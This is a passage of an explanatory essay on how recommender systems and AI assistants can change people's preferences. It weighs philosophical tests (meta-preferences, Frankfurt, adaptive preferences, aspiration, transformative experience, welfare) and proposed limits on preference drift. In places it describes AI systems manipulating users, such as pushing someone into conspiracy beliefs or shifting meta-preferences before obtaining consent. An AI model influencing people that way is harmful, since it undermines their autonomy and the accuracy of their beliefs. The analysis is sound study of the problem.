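ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule would block the theories because of Bob's original preferences, but it would also block the nudge because of Diana's preferences when she is tired.

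A system that follows a person's initial preferences may even have to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant that follows his initial preferences should push him into poetry. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

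Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use. An obvious reply is that the numbers leave out what separates the two cases. For instance, Bob comes to believe falsehoods, and Diana may have signed up for a trainer. They accept that their model is incomplete and can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own preferences, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts as scores. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when an AI is trained on moral judgements that change over time, whether it should follow the change depends on what caused it. Philosophers have proposed several tests that use such information.

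### Asking people first

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would benefit him, while one that showed him only mushroom-free recipes could leave him stuck with a preference he doesn't want.

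People also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to come to like jazz by listening to it but object if an advertiser engineered the same change. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender could predict how an item might change a user and ask permission before showing it. Film ratings already give viewers a similar warning about violence.

Consent would separate Diana from Bob if she had asked for a trainer and he had never asked for conspiracy theories. But the woman who took up climbing hadn't asked for her new hobby either, and requiring permission in advance might have kept her from taking it up. Platforms also can't yet predict how a video will change someone's tastes. Ashton and Franklin themselves point out that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then get their consent honestly. They say nobody yet knows how easy this would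 be, but that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of desires about desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire not to want one. If he smokes anyway, Frankfurt would say he is estranged from himself, because he acts on a desire he rejects. On this view, a change in someone's desires is good if they endorse the new desire on reflection, whether or not they agreed to the change beforehand.

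This test handles many ordinary complaints about feeds. For example, a man who has come to like crash footage and wishes he hadn't has changed for the worse by his own standards. The test also doesn't depend on remembering exactly what someone used to want, so the climber's new hobby doesn't count as a change for the worse.

Asking whether people want to have the preferences they have fails for the most committed believers. Bob watches conspiracy videos without guilt. Once he believes that the government is hiding the truth, he will probably think that everyone ought to want to know about it. If the videos produced both his interest and his approval of it, his approval is little evidence that the change was good. Asking whether he endorses that approval doesn't solve the problem, because a thorough conversion would change that answer too. The model that divides users into an impulsive self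 and a reflective self has the same limitation, because a feed can also change the reflective self.

### Adapting to what is on offer

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously giving up on what they can't have. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who accept bad treatment as normal because they have never had a realistic alternative. Such a woman may say she is content, but Nussbaum denies that this makes her situation just.

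A feed can restrict what people encounter without forbidding anything. Suppose a music app stops suggesting folk songs to a listener, and after two years she no longer misses them. The app could test whether her preference is adaptive, meaning that it adjusted to what was on offer, by suggesting folk again for a month. If she wanted it back, her contentment would have been a result of the narrow selection. The simulated users in Carroll's earlier work on "safe shifts" adapted to their recommendations in a similar way.

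But adapting to circumstances is often healthy. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming has adjusted her preferences to her options, but her enjoyment is still real. The test also misses cases like Bob's, where the feed added something to his life and may have left everything else available. It is most useful for detecting interests that weakened without the user noticing because the feed stopped showing related content, and of little use for judging new interests.

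### Aspiration and transformative experience

Some people try to acquire a value before they fully understand it, which Agnes Callard calls aspiration. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear what makes the music good, so its quality can't be her whole reason for listening. She also listens because she knows her appreciation is lacking and wants to improve it. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) adds that signing up for a music course needn't be inauthentic, because the student must already have cared a little about the music to enrol.

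Aspiration takes continued effort. According to *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the idea that people decide once to be changed and the change then happens on its own. A teenager who follows a cello channel, practises, and keeps returning to pieces she doesn't yet enjoy is aspiring. A man who has watched cello videos every night because they start automatically has drifted into his taste for the cello, even if it is the same as hers. On this view, a recommender can support aspiration by offering slightly harder pieces to someone who is trying to learn.

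But many good interests begin by accident, and the climber wasn't aspiring to anything when the first video appeared. People can also aspire to terrible things. The brother may have begun with a vague sense that he didn't understand how power works, then studied hard for a year to understand it. We can't say that he wasn't learning to appreciate a real value without judging the value itself.

L. A. Paul's work concerns changes that people can't properly assess in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience is transformative if it teaches people what something is like in a way nothing else could, and also changes their core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and ideological conversion may be another. If a change is transformative, people can't give informed consent to it beforehand, no matter what a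 platform discloses.

Critics think Paul exaggerates. Someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like, and a person with a good imagination might work it out from babysitting. This would apply even more to most changes that a feed produces, since the effects of a month of gardening videos are easier to imagine than parenthood. But the encyclopedia also describes how love can transform people through trivial steps, from a smile to coffee to dinner. A feed could work in the same way, and then no single recommendation would be important enough for anyone to ask for consent.

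Paul suggests that people can rationally choose such an experience to discover who they will become. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out a person's existing commitments and the moral reasons for or against the change. For example, curiosity about what it is like to despise one's neighbours would be a poor reason to spend a year learning to despise them.

### What makes a life go better

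Another approach judges a change by its results, whatever the person thinks of them. Philosophers disagree about what makes a result good. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* contrasts the view that people's reasons come from their desires with the view that reasons come from objective facts about value, and notes that theories of welfare divide similarly. If health, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, the moon-landing enthusiast has lost something by coming to believe a falsehood, even if he never regrets it.

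This is the simplest way to separate the siblings, and it doesn't require anyone to choose between a person's earlier and later selves. The difficulty is deciding what counts and how much. In the 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, participants became slightly happier and knew less about the news. Whether that was a gain or a loss depends on how much one values knowledge relative to mood. Paul and Sunstein think welfare might settle cases in which people would be happy either way, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different goods can be compared.

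Letting a platform apply its own list is also risky. If a company decided its users would be better off more religious, or less religious, and adjusted their feeds accordingly, it would have a great deal of power over people who disagree with it. Objective measures are safer for detecting damage, such as lost sleep or debts, than for deciding what people should become.

### Authenticity, control and explanation

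Brown argues that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse and when they understand themselves. In Brown's view, current recommenders make it harder for people to act on the desires they endorse, but sometimes help them understand themselves.

The first problem is that watch time data doesn't show which desires a person endorses. Suppose someone skips one video and stops for 12 seconds on the next. They may have liked it, or they may consider such videos a waste of time. They may have been hate-watching, or a spouse may have started talking to them. The system records the same 12 seconds in each case. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design". That is a fair criticism of ranking by watch time, but it applies less to likes and reposts, which matched people's values fairly well in the study of X's feed.

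Recommendations can also prompt people to ask who they are. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle warns that relying on an algorithm to learn one's own mind means no longer making up one's mind for oneself. Brown replies that House didn't defer to the software, but answered for herself a question that its recommendations had raised.

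Guessing why an item appeared can mislead people, however. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. The system chose the content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, but Farah infers that she must behave like a conservative. She starts seeing less of her relatives, damaging those relationships to correct a trait she may not have.

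Brown therefore wants users to be able to control their feeds and to be told why they see what they see. Users could control a feed by answering surveys, choosing alternative rankings from outside companies, or instructing the system in conversation. Telling Farah that "people like you watched this" isn't enough, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address. Brown admits that such explanations are technically difficult and that most users ignore the controls they already have.

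The two goals can also conflict. If House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she would never have seen the playlist. Brown suggests that a system could mention patterns it has detected and ask whether the user wants more. This would preserve some surprises. But a message that someone's behaviour resembles that of bisexual people is itself a strong influence, and it could be unwelcome or dangerous if another person saw the screen. It would be hard to tell whether such a message had revealed something about the user or helped to create it.

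### Limits on how far a system may shift people

If nobody can agree on which changes are good, a regulator or company could instead limit their size. *Constructive Alignment* proposes two limits, both measured against a baseline system:

Δ(t) = distance between a person's expected preferences at time t under the system and under the baseline

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

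δ (delta) is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and B is the largest total gap allowed over the whole period. Suppose an app introduces a man to chess, and a score from 0 to 1 represents his interest in it. Under the baseline, his score would have stayed at 0.2.

| Month | Interest with the app | Gap from the baseline | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
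| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

If the monthly limit δ is 0.35 and the budget B is 1, the app stays within the monthly limit but exceeds the budget in month five, although the man's interest stopped growing in month three. This happens because the sum counts the gap again every month he keeps the hobby. The monthly limit is meant to control the speed of change, but it would have allowed the whole shift from 0.2 to 0.5 in a single month. Limiting how much the gap can grow from one month to the next would control the speed better.

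The formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages over what might happen. A system that was equally likely to push a moderate to the far left or the far right could leave the average in the middle and satisfy both limits. The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so developing a passion for chess could count as much toward the limits as coming to believe the moon landings were faked.

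Choosing the baseline is harder still. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that for some purposes the baseline should be a system that intervenes as little as possible, and for education a human tutor. The man's app has shifted him by 0.3 compared with an app that never mentions chess, but perhaps not at all compared with a good chess teacher. Using no intervention as the baseline also means accepting whatever would have happened anyway. A recommender that helped a gambler stop would use up its budget even if he would otherwise have sunk further into debt.

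The proposal therefore adds other conditions. A system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and people should approve of the whole process at the end. It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The approval condition has the same weakness as the "final preferences" rule, since Bob would approve. The accuracy condition protects him better, if someone can reliably judge the facts.

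### Where the tests agree

Most of these approaches support similar requirements for how a system influences people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the case for disclosure, people's endorsement on reflection, ways to contest and reverse its influence, and measures of well-being that don't depend on engagement.

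Disclosure helps people give consent and avoid Farah's mistake. Reversibility protects earlier preferences without making them permanent, and it lets people discover whether they had merely adapted to a narrow feed. Every few months, a platform could show users how its profile of their interests had changed and offer to restore an earlier version. Restoring the users' earlier preferences would be harder. When Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm, people's political opinions didn't move back, possibly because they still followed accounts the algorithm had shown them. A useful reset would have to cover those accounts too.

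People who have changed may not complain, so it is important to have measures of harm that don't depend on their own reports. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers criteria for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. Signs include feeling "talked into" a moral position and later resenting it, and the user has to connect the regret to something the chatbot said or did. Under these criteria, not every change of mind is the software's fault, but they would miss someone who is happy believing the moon landing was faked. Checking whether people's beliefs have become less accurate, or whether they have lost sleep or friends, could reveal harm that they don't report.

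Even if a system met all these conditions, some cases would remain in dispute. Suppose a secular woman starts watching sermons that her feed recommends, and the platform tells her why they appear. Over two years she becomes devout. She would once have been appalled by this, but she now fully endorses the change and could reset the feed at any time. The change passes Frankfurt's test but fails a rule based on her initial preferences. To judge it by the objective approach, we would have to decide whether her religion is true or good for her.

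Suppose another user is a young man who wants to be a surgeon. His feed introduces him to people who live cheaply in vans, and he decides he would rather have free time. The feed has helped him if he is content because he learned that he never wanted the long hours, but his preference may be adaptive if he is content only because he stopped seeing anyone who enjoys medicine. Showing him both kinds of life for a few months might reveal which explanation is right. If he still preferred the van, people who think a surgeon's life is more worthwhile would continue to regard the change as a loss, but people who give his considered judgement the final say would not.
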